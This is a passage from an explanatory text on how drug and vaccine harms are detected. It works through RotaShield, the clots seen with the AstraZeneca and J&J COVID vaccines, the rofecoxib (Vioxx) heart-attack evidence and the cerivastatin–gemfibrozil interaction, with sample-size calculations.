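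By this count, the United States lost more by going without RotaShield than it would have by keeping it. The count leaves out whether parents would have vaccinated a healthy infant with a product known to cause bowel obstructions, and how keeping it would have affected trust in other vaccines. The large safety trial also did not cause the whole delay, since RotaTeq was still in mid-stage testing in 1999. The case for accepting the risk was much stronger in countries where rotavirus killed many children, and the CDC said the committee's decision might not apply there.

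### Clots with low platelets

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines use a modified adenovirus to carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein into cells. In a small number of people, they cause thrombosis with thrombocytopenia, which means blood clots together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. This combination is unusual because a shortage of platelets normally makes people bleed. The clots also tend to form in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain.

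AstraZeneca's vaccine went into general use in Britain on 4 January 2021, and the EU authorised it on 29 January. About 12,000 people had received it in the trials behind the EU decision. Britain later estimated the risk of blood clots with low platelet counts at roughly 1 in 100,000 for people over 50 and 1 in 50,000 for younger adults. At 1 in 100,000, those trials had about an 11% chance of including at least one case.

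In early March, doctors in several European countries reported severe clots in recently vaccinated people, many of them young and healthy. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, 41 days after the EU authorised it. A week later the EMA said that 12 cases of clots in the brain's venous sinuses had been reported in people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, when 1.35 would have been expected. By then about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. On 7 April the agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect.

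Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed a similar course. The FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 developed clots in the brain's venous sinuses with low platelets. About 6.8 million doses had been given by then. By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases of the syndrome, about 3 per million doses, including nine deaths, and it restricted the vaccine's use.

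Johnson & Johnson's main trial had included a case. About 22,000 of its roughly 44,000 participants received the vaccine, and one of them, a 25-year-old man, had a clot in the brain's venous sinuses in the autumn of 2020. The company paused the trial, then resumed it after investigators could not establish a cause. At 3 cases per million doses, a group of 22,000 people had only about a 7% chance of including one. As with RotaShield, the trial contained evidence of the harm, but nobody could interpret it until other cases appeared.

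Those other cases were recognisable because the syndrome hardly ever occurs by coincidence. At a rate of 15 per million people a year, which is near the top of published estimates, about four ordinary clots in the brain's venous sinuses would be expected among 6.8 million people followed for two weeks. Chance would produce six or more about one time in five, so the American cases would have looked unremarkable if judged only as clots. But only about one in twelve ordinary cases involves low platelets, so the expected number with both features is about 0.3, and the chance of six or more is roughly one in a million.

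Doctors also had a way to confirm individual cases. In March 2021, researchers in Germany and Norway noticed that the patients resembled people with a rare reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, in which antibodies bind to a platelet protein and set off clotting. Tests found antibodies of the same type in vaccinated patients who had never received heparin, and later in the young man from the Johnson & Johnson trial. No comparable test exists for a drug-induced heart attack, which looks like any other, and researchers took years to establish that the painkiller rofecoxib caused extra heart attacks.

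The scale of the campaign also helped. Millions of people received the same product within weeks, while doctors and regulators were watching it closely. By contrast, RotaShield's 1.5 million doses had been spread over about nine months. But this would have helped little if regulators had counted only clots in general. When the EMA counted all clots together in March 2021, it found fewer reports after AstraZeneca's vaccine than it would have expected in the general population.

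## Rofecoxib and the extra heart attacks

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the rate of heart attacks. Because heart attacks are common in people who take no drug, the harm was not obvious even after millions of people had used it. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 because of a randomised trial with 2,586 patients, fewer than half the number in the trials before approval. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, and others have presented the case as a reminder that serious side effects sometimes emerge only when large numbers of people use a drug in ordinary conditions. That account fits RotaShield well, but it is misleading about rofecoxib.

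Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib to block only COX-2 and so spare the stomach. But COX-1 also helps to make thromboxane, which causes platelets to clump, and COX-2 makes much of the body's prostacyclin, which stops them from clumping. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely.

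Merck knew of this possibility early. Bruce Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the US Senate that the company's scientists had suggested in November 1996 that patients on rofecoxib would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. By April 1998 they had evidence that drugs of this type reduce the production of prostacyclin.

### What the approval trials could not settle

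The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, told the same Senate hearing that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug in the trials and that the data showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Psaty, working from the FDA medical officer's review, put the number on rofecoxib at 3,629, out of 5,771 patients in 58 studies. Either count is at least twice the EU median for an ordinary medicine. About 750 patients had taken 12.5 or 25 mg a day for more than a year, far more than the 100 recommended in guideline E1. Most of the other use was short-term.

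The medical officer noticed a possible problem before approval. In the six-week studies, 12 of the 1,631 patients on at least 12.5 mg of rofecoxib a day had a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1 of the 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on rofecoxib, but that group was also four times as large, so it would have had 12 or more of the 13 events about 23% of the time even if the drug had no effect. The officer wrote that the available data could not answer the question with certainty and that "A larger database will be needed". According to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, the reviewers found it hard to draw conclusions from so few events at such varied doses and lengths of treatment.

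Kweder's description and the medical officer's are compatible. The trials showed no increase that the FDA could distinguish from chance, but they were too small to rule one out.

A single small trial could also give an alarming figure. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the senators that a Merck trial called study 090 had found nearly a sevenfold increase in heart attacks before rofecoxib was approved (*Testimony of David J. Graham*, 2004). *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a 2001 review by Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, reports that six of 390 patients on rofecoxib in that trial had a serious cardiovascular event of any kind, compared with two of 392 on an older painkiller and one of 196 on placebo. The sevenfold figure is therefore based on at most six heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. In a similar trial,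 study 085, one of 424 patients on rofecoxib had such an event, compared with two of the 618 other patients.

### Comparing two rates of a common event

The rule of three is little help with heart attacks, because some patients in any large trial will have one whatever they take. Investigators have to compare the rates in the trial's two arms, and they need enough patients to tell a real difference from chance.

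They usually accept two risks of error. With a two-sided significance level of 5%, a trial of a harmless drug will wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. With 80% power, a trial will detect an effect of the assumed size four times in five. If p₁ is the yearly rate on placebo and p₂ the rate on the drug, the number of patients needed in each arm for one year is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

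The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% level and 80% power. Mukherjee and colleagues report a heart attack rate of 0.52% a year among 23,407 people who took placebo in four aspirin trials, so 0.5% is a reasonable baseline. If a drug doubles this to 1%, the term in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025. Their ratio is 595, and multiplying it by (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives about 4,700 patients in each arm.

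| Relative risk of heart attack | Heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year on the drug (5 on placebo) | Patients needed in each arm for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 580 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,550 |
| 2 | 10 | 4,700 |
| 1.43 | 7.15 | 20,500 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 86,000 |

The relative risk of 1.43 comes from a later pooled analysis of Merck's placebo-controlled trials. Detecting an increase of that size takes more than four times as many patients as detecting a doubling of risk, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in risk between the two groups.

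A trial needs many patients to detect extra heart attacks mainly because heart attacks also happen without the drug. If a drug gave 5 in every 1,000 patients a disease that nobody otherwise gets, a trial would need only 600 patients by the rule of three. If the drug causes 5 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, on top of the 5 that would happen anyway, a trial needs 9,400 patients across two arms.

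The 5,000 patients in rofecoxib's approval database would have been enough to detect a doubling of heart attacks only if all of them had taken the drug for a year and about as many others had taken a placebo for a year. With 750 patients in each arm for a year, the chance of detecting it would be about one in five.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

When it approved rofecoxib, the FDA (1999) said that only larger studies could show whether the drug caused fewer serious stomach problems. Merck had already begun one, the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial, in January 1999. Investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for osteoarthritis. They followed the patients for an average of eight months.

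Two features of VIGOR's design made the heart results hard to interpret. The trial had no placebo group because, as Kweder explained, patients without pain relief would have suffered and left the study. It also excluded people who took low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, since aspirin can itself cause stomach bleeding. The investigators had not listed cardiovascular events as a safety outcome at the start. When an interim analysis showed an excess of them in one group, a safety board asked for an independent review of each case.

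Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach and upper bowel events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But they had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.15 on naproxen. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 such patients with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would prevent 24 stomach events, about 8 of them severe, and lead to 6 more heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while the stomach events usually are not.

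The full data included 24 heart attacks, 20 in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group. If the two drugs carried the same risk, 20 or more of the 24 would occur in the rofecoxib group less than one time in a thousand. Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation. Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks, or naproxen prevented them, or both.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* article that reported the results in November 2000 favoured the idea that naproxen protected the heart. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the article gave the risk of stomach events on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. The heart attack figure was 0.2, so readers had to invert it to see that heart attacks were about five times as common on rofecoxib. Shari Targum, who reviewed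 the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea that it protected the heart.

The theory had some support in pharmacology. Mukherjee and colleagues report that naproxen blocked platelet clumping by 93% in a laboratory test, compared with 92% for low-dose aspirin. Flurbiprofen, a drug of the same type, reduced heart attacks by 70% in one trial.

However, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole fivefold difference. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25% to 30%. If naproxen prevented 30%, rofecoxib would still have multiplied the rate by 5 × 0.7, or 3.5. The confidence interval for the fivefold ratio ran from 1.68 to 20.13, and even the lower limit would leave a small increase (1.68 × 0.7, or about 1.2). *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues,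 2004) combined the observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it reduced heart attacks by only 14%.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with the 0.52% annual rate from the aspirin trials. The rate on rofecoxib was significantly higher, and they concluded that the drug might promote clots. But the comparison also gives some support to Merck's theory. At 0.52% a year, each arm of VIGOR would have had about 14 heart attacks. The rofecoxib group had 6 more than that and the naproxen group had 10 fewer, so more of the gap came from the naproxen side. Mukherjee and colleagues warned that the two sets of patients differed, since VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of a heart attack, and the trial had excluded many people with heart disease. The most likely explanation is that rofecoxib did raise the risk, by less than five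 times, and that naproxen's mild protection or luck widened the gap.

### Three missing heart attacks

Five years after publishing VIGOR, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The editors had known about these cases since 2001, when the FDA released fuller data, but had assumed that its authors learned of them too late to include them. A memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which lawyers had obtained by subpoena, showed that at least two authors knew about the cases four and a half months before publication. A computer diskette also showed that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

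The table compares the results with and without the three cases. It shows separately the patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin.

| Patients | Heart attacks without the three cases (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk | Heart attacks with the three cases (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 | 20, 4 | 5.00 |
| Should have been taking aspirin | 8, 0 | no upper bound | 8, 0 | no upper bound |
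| No need for aspirin | 9, 4 | 2.25 | 12, 4 | 3.00 |

The omission changed the overall result only a little. It mattered more for the claim that heart attacks were a problem mainly in the roughly 4% of patients who should have been on aspirin, which Curfman and colleagues called misleading. Even with the three cases included, the increase among patients who did not need aspirin was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.91 to 12.78).

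### A cautious label and conflicting records

According to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), Merck completed VIGOR in March 2000 and gave the FDA the findings in June. An advisory committee discussed them in February 2001, and the label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the data. Meanwhile, Merck continued to advertise the drug heavily. In September 2001 the FDA's advertising division told Merck that some of its promotions were misleading and that its naproxen explanation was only hypothetical.

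The new label described the higher rate of heart attacks relative to naproxen and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. But this information appeared under precautions, and the FDA did not require a boxed warning. The label also included placebo-controlled trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems, which had found no increase in cardiovascular risk. At a press conference, Merck suggested that these data tempered the precaution (*Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk*, Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly, 2002). Graham testified that the new label did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

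Spontaneous reports could not settle the question, because they work best for events that rarely happen by coincidence. By October 2000 the FDA's database held 26 American reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib and 37 in people taking celecoxib (Celebrex), a competing COX-2 drug. Doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions for the two drugs in the year to July 2000. If each prescription lasted a month and 0.5% of users would have had a heart attack each year anyway, about 40,000 heart attacks would have occurred among users that year by coincidence.

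Researchers turned instead to medical records. Some studies found a raised risk, mostly at the 50 mg dose, and others found none. The FDA helped to fund one of the largest, which Graham ran with Kaiser Permanente in California. It was a nested case-control study, in which the researchers drew both the cases and the comparison patients from one group, adults who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers between 1999 and 2001. The group had 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths over 2.3 million person-years, and the researchers matched each case with four similar patients.

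*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) reported that the odds ratio for rofecoxib compared with celecoxib was 3.58 at doses above 25 mg and 1.47 at 25 mg or less (confidence interval 0.99 to 2.17 for the lower dose). Naproxen gave no protection, and its users had slightly more heart attacks than people who had stopped taking such painkillers some time earlier.

Studies like this are difficult because doctors do not choose drugs at random. A doctor might give rofecoxib to patients with fragile stomachs, who may also be older and have weaker hearts. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but an unmeasured difference could produce an odds ratio of 1.47 more easily than one of 3.58.

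### APPROVe and the withdrawal

A long placebo-controlled trial avoids this problem, but it could not be done in arthritis patients who needed pain relief. Merck ran its long placebo-controlled trials in people with other conditions, where it hoped to find new uses for the drug. One of these, the Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx (APPROVe) trial, tested whether three years on rofecoxib would stop polyps from growing back in the large bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to placebo at 108 centres in 29 countries.

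Outside specialists reviewed each possible clotting event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. They confirmed 46 events in the rofecoxib group (1.50 per 100 patient-years) and 26 in the placebo group (0.78 per 100 patient-years), a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Heart attacks made up much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group.

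APPROVe could detect a doubling with far fewer than 4,700 patients in each arm because it followed people for about two and a half years on average and counted strokes and other clots as well as heart attacks. For rates of 0.78% and 1.50%, the formula requires about 3,400 patient-years in each arm, and the trial had 3,059 in one and 3,327 in the other. It was barely large enough to find a doubling and would probably have missed a 43% increase.

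The trial's safety board recommended stopping it about two months before its planned end. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, told the agency the next day that the company would withdraw the drug, and announced the decision on 30 September.

Merck emphasised that the difference appeared only after 18 months, but this delay was probably a result of small numbers and does not show that taking the drug for a few months was safe. There were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, and 24 and 6 in the next 18. Bresalier and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the data, and the confidence interval for the first 18 months ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so it did not exclude a doubling of risk. In VIGOR, which used twice the dose, the groups began to diverge after about two months. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports later follow-up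 of the APPROVe patients, which used a narrower set of outcomes and found 59 events on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo. The ratio between the groups did not change substantially over time, and the data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

### When the risk was knowable

Kweder told the Senate that APPROVe was the first trial to show a difference between rofecoxib and placebo. Critics replied that combining the existing trials would have revealed the risk years earlier. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the trials in date order and recalculate the pooled result each time to see when the evidence first became convincing.

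Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions, with heart attacks as the main outcome. By the end of 2000 the relative risk was 2.30, based on 52 heart attacks in 20,742 patients. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

A weakness of this analysis is that it combined trials against placebo, naproxen and other painkillers. VIGOR alone had 24 heart attacks, so it may account for nearly half of the 52 in the analysis, and the dispute about naproxen also affects the pooled figure. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that the result depended on the comparison drug (p = 0.41), but with so few heart attacks that test could easily have missed a real difference.

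Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, 30 in all. They counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events. By June 2001 the relative risk in the pooled trials had reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, p = 0.05.

| Data available up to | Jüni and colleagues: heart attacks, all comparison groups | Ross and colleagues: deaths and clotting events, placebo only |
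|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| December 2001 | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) | |
| April 2002 | | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

Merck rejected the analysis by Ross and colleagues. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* quotes a Merck spokesman as saying that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", and reports that all the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Six of the trials, with 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, had never been published and became available only through the lawsuits, so Merck could have done this analysis in 2001 but outside researchers could not.

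Merck had pooled its trials at the time and reached the opposite conclusion. Its analysis covered more than 28,000 patients and found no significant difference between rofecoxib and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. The company's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) presented this as a reason to regard the VIGOR result as an exception. But the pooled trials contained only about 14,000 patient-years, which Merck divided among three comparisons. By the formula above, detecting a 43% increase in heart attacks would require about 41,000 patient-years, so the lack of a significant difference did not show that the drug was safe.

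The critics' method tests the accumulating data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 at one of several checks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The later results are more convincing because the relative risk stayed near 1.4 while its confidence interval narrowed.

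The evidence by 2001 supported a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk, though it was less decisive than Jüni and colleagues suggest. In *Failing the Public Health*, Eric Topol (2004) recalls that he and his co-authors had called such a trial mandatory in August 2001. He wanted it to include patients with heart disease, who often have arthritis too. Merck drew up a protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes in 2002, but the answer came from APPROVe, a trial about bowel polyps. Kweder credited that answer to the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials, but APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, four months before the FDA received the VIGOR results.

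### Estimating the number of extra cases

Graham told the Senate that rofecoxib had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He stressed that this range came from applying the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe to American use of the drug, though accounts of his testimony sometimes attribute it to the Kaiser study. The Kaiser data gave a much lower figure, nearly 28,000, which he regarded as extremely conservative.

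His argument for why the numbers were so large had three parts: millions of people would take the drug, heart attacks are fairly common, and so even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands. The number of extra cases is

patient-years of use × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

The Senate committee cited a report that 20 million Americans had taken rofecoxib. Suppose, for illustration, that each took it for six months, which makes 10 million patient-years. At a baseline risk of 0.5% a year, 50,000 of them would have had a heart attack without the drug. A relative risk of 2 would add 50,000 heart attacks, and a relative risk of 1.43 would add 21,500.

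The number of extra heart attacks depends on the baseline rate as well as the relative risk. VIGOR excluded many people with heart disease, but in one study of ordinary use, 42% of the people on rofecoxib had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Among people taking naproxen in the community, the heart attack rate was 1.16 per 100 patient-years, about eight times the rate in VIGOR's naproxen group. Doubling that community rate over 10 million patient-years would add 116,000 heart attacks.

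Both of Graham's estimates are open to objections. VIGOR's fivefold ratio probably overstates rofecoxib's own effect, for the reasons already given, and it applies to a dose most patients did not take. The Kaiser estimate of 28,000 compares rofecoxib with celecoxib, which may also cause heart attacks. In one trial celecoxib raised cardiovascular events two- to threefold compared with placebo, though a nearly identical trial found almost no increase. If celecoxib does raise the risk, the Kaiser estimate is too low. Graham also said that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died, but in the Kaiser study the proportion was 27%. The evidence supports a total in the tens of thousands more firmly than one of 100,000 or more.

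### How much proof of harm to require

Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's standard of evidence. The agency usually approves a drug only if the evidence that it works meets a 95% standard, which protects patients from useless medicines. He argued that the FDA applied the same standard to harm, treating a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Showing a modest increase in a common event with that certainty takes an enormous study, which he said could not be done. He said that by this standard, the FDA would consider a pistol unloaded even if 90 of its 100 chambers contained bullets.

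The analogies are wrong about what a significance test measures. An 80% chance of rain is the probability that it will rain. Significance at the 5% level means that, if the drug were harmless, a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the drug is dangerous. That probability also depends on other evidence, such as how the drug affects clotting. Rofecoxib's effect on prostacyclin was known, so an FDA reviewer could reasonably have thought a real risk more likely than not before any result was statistically significant.

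His underlying objection still holds. If a trial is too small to show that a drug works, the drug stays off the market and the company has a reason to run a bigger trial, but if a trial is too small to show that an approved drug is harmful, the drug stays on the market and its maker has little reason to look further. For example, the Kaiser study's odds ratio for the ordinary dose was 1.47 with a p-value of 0.054, just missing the 5% level, yet APPROVe found about twice the rate of clotting events at 25 mg a day.

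A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms. If researchers test a harmless drug for twenty possible effects, they can expect one significant difference at the 5% level and four at the 20% level. Some of these would lead to warnings that deter patients from useful drugs, as may have happened with GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts. Graham was also wrong that large safety trials are impossible. Psaty pointed out that companies ran large, long-term trials of statins at the FDA's insistence, after an older cholesterol drug, clofibrate, turned out to reduce heart attacks but increase deaths.

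Kweder's testimony defended the FDA's preference for trials without directly addressing the 95% standard. Heart attacks have many strong risk factors, including smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure, and she argued that studies of medical records struggle to separate these from the effect of a drug. She said long placebo-controlled trials, several of which were already under way, offered the best chance of measuring the risk. She also disputed Graham's claim that managers had pressed him to drop his conclusion that nobody should take the high dose. She said agency scientists had questioned whether the data supported that conclusion, since the label already advised against long-term use at that dose, and that he had revised it voluntarily.

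The FDA's next decision relied on less proof than Graham had accused it of demanding. In April 2005 two senior officials reviewed the whole class of painkillers in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005). They found that the trials disagreed, that studies of medical records could not settle whether there was a modest increase in risk, and that most of the older drugs had never had a long placebo-controlled trial. They still recommended a boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes for every prescription drug in the class until better data were available.

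They were more cautious about taking drugs off the market. They recommended asking Pfizer to withdraw another COX-2 drug, valdecoxib, because it also caused severe skin reactions and had no proven advantage over the alternatives. They recommended that celecoxib stay on sale with a stronger warning, and that the FDA carefully review any proposal from Merck to bring rofecoxib back.

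## Cerivastatin, natalizumab and harm under uncommon conditions

Rofecoxib raised the risk of a common illness in a broad range of patients. Other drugs, including the cholesterol drug cerivastatin and the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, have done most of their damage in a small group, such as people who also take a certain second drug or carry a certain virus. The average rate of harm over all users then overstates the danger to most of them and badly understates it for the small group.

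### Average and conditional rates

Suppose a condition holds in a fraction q of exposures. The harm occurs at rate p₁ when the condition holds, which is the conditional failure rate, and at rate p₀ when it does not. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each situation arises:

overall rate = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients meets the condition, 1 in 10 of those patients is harmed, and the harm never occurs otherwise. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, investigators who enroll patients without regard to the condition need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Investigators who already suspect the condition and test only patients who meet it need about 30.

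In general, unsorted testing takes 3/(q·p₁) exposures and targeted testing takes 3/p₁, so targeting reduces the number by a factor of 1/q, however dangerous the condition is. This reduction is large enough that investigators can be wrong about most of their suspicions and still need fewer exposures. Testing 100 candidate conditions with 30 exposures each takes 3,000 exposures, a tenth of the unsorted number. But 30 exposures reliably reveal only conditions that cause harm in at least about 1 in 10 exposures, and the method finds nothing if the true condition is missing from the list.

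Premarket trials often exclude the condition altogether. If no case occurs in such a trial, 3/n is a ceiling on p₀ alone. The trial gives no information about p₁, which could be as high as 1, so the ceiling on the overall rate in ordinary use is q + (1 − q)·3/n, where q is the share of users with the condition. For a programme of 1,787 patients, the median for ordinary medicines in the EU, 3/n is 1 in 596. If 1.5% of eventual users have a condition that the trials excluded, the ceiling rises to 1.7%, or 1 in 60. Doubling the number of trial patients lowers it only to 1.6%.

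### What the cerivastatin trials left out

Cerivastatin, which Bayer sold as Baycol, was a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the liver needs to make it. The FDA approved it in June 1997, and Bayer launched it in the United States in February 1998. Statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys and kill. Doctors look for early muscle damage by measuring blood levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from injured muscle.

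*Cerivastatin (Baycol) for cholesterol* (Butner, 2001) reports that more than 4,000 people took part in cerivastatin's trials, and describes two of the trials in detail. Both compared the drug with a placebo, one in 349 people for eight weeks and the other in 41 people for four weeks. Both excluded people with diabetes and anyone taking another lipid-lowering drug. The larger trial also excluded people with muscle disease or raised creatine kinase, and people taking erythromycin, niacin or immunosuppressants, several of which make muscle damage more likely in statin users. Its investigators stopped treatment if a patient's creatine kinase reached ten times the normal limit, or three times with muscle pain or weakness.

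These rules made sense in trials that measured how far cerivastatin lowers cholesterol, because a second lipid-lowering drug would have confused the result. In ordinary practice, however, doctors might add gemfibrozil, a drug from the fibrate group, for patients who had high triglycerides (another blood fat) as well as high cholesterol.

In *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, Psaty, Furberg and colleagues used published research and Bayer documents made public during a Texas lawsuit to reconstruct what followed. About 1.5% of cerivastatin users also took gemfibrozil. A review of 36 trials combining a statin with a fibrate found none that used cerivastatin. All four authors had worked as paid experts for people suing Bayer, and they acknowledge that court exhibits may give an incomplete picture of what the company did.

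### Five of the first six American patients

By 28 May 1998, about 100 days after cerivastatin's launch, Bayer had received seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or a marked rise in creatine kinase in people taking the drug. Six of these patients were apparently American, and five of the six were also taking gemfibrozil. Psaty and colleagues calculate that if gemfibrozil made no difference, the chance of five of the six taking it would be about 1 in 220 million.

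Analysts can detect a condition like this one without a full count of users or cases by comparing how common it is among the cases with how common it is among users. According to a Bayer e-mail from October 1999, about 60% of rhabdomyolysis cases involved gemfibrozil. The odds of taking gemfibrozil were 0.6/0.4 among the cases and 0.015/0.985 among all users. The ratio of these odds suggests that the combination was roughly 100 times as dangerous as cerivastatin alone. Under-reporting doesn't affect this ratio if doctors report cases with and without gemfibrozil equally often. That may no longer have been true by 1999, since Bayer had already added gemfibrozil to the label's warnings and doctors may have been more likely to report cases that fitted them.

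In the American reports, the four gemfibrozil patients whose length of treatment was recorded fell ill within about a month of starting cerivastatin. An eight-week trial was therefore long enough to reveal the harm, but it missed the harm because it did not enroll the patients at risk.

### A test with ten people

Investigators could also have found the interaction before anyone fell ill. Two enzymes, CYP2C8 and CYP3A4, break down cerivastatin, and having two routes gives some protection if another drug blocks one, as *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs* explains. Gemfibrozil blocks CYP2C8, and CYP3A4 alone was not enough to compensate.

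Psaty and colleagues describe an experiment published in 2002 in which Backman and colleagues gave ten people gemfibrozil or a placebo for three days, and a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin on the third day. With gemfibrozil, the amount of cerivastatin in the blood over time was on average about 5.6 times as high as with the placebo, so the 0.3 mg dose acted like 1.7 mg.

A patient who took an ordinary 0.3 mg tablet with gemfibrozil was in effect taking more than 1.6 mg, a dose Bayer had already tested. By July 1999 the company had the results of that trial, in which about 12% of patients had severe rises in creatine kinase. Company scientists concluded that it was not acceptable to study the dose in a broad population, and a company committee decided not to publish the results.

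No company can test a new drug in combination with every other drug on the market. But a 1990 report in *JAMA* had described muscle damage from gemfibrozil taken with another statin, lovastatin, so gemfibrozil was an obvious drug to test with cerivastatin. Psaty and colleagues think that whether the two drugs interact could have been settled within weeks of the first reports. Bayer planned an interaction study in December 1999, and company minutes recorded in April 2001 that gemfibrozil raised cerivastatin levels two- to sevenfold.

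### Warnings that doctors did not follow

Bayer strengthened the cerivastatin label in stages. In July 1998 it added a warning that doctors should generally avoid combining the drug with fibrates. In May 1999 it expanded the warning about gemfibrozil, while acknowledging that nobody had assessed whether the two drugs interacted. In December 1999 it made the combination a contraindication, meaning doctors should never prescribe the two together.

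The contraindication had little visible effect. Psaty and colleagues report that gemfibrozil was involved in 63% of confirmed rhabdomyolysis cases from March to August 1999, 70% over the next six months, and 62% from March to July 2000. A specialist review by Butner, published in February 2001, 14 months after the contraindication, still relied on the May 1999 label. It mentioned that gemfibrozil might raise the risk of rhabdomyolysis, but it left the drug off its list of contraindications and called cerivastatin's drug interactions "minimal".

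By late June 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 fatal cases of rhabdomyolysis in Americans taking cerivastatin. Bayer withdrew the drug on 8 August. Two weeks later, in one public hospital system, 18 of the 35 patients known to have been taking cerivastatin with gemfibrozil were still taking both.

### Measuring the two rates

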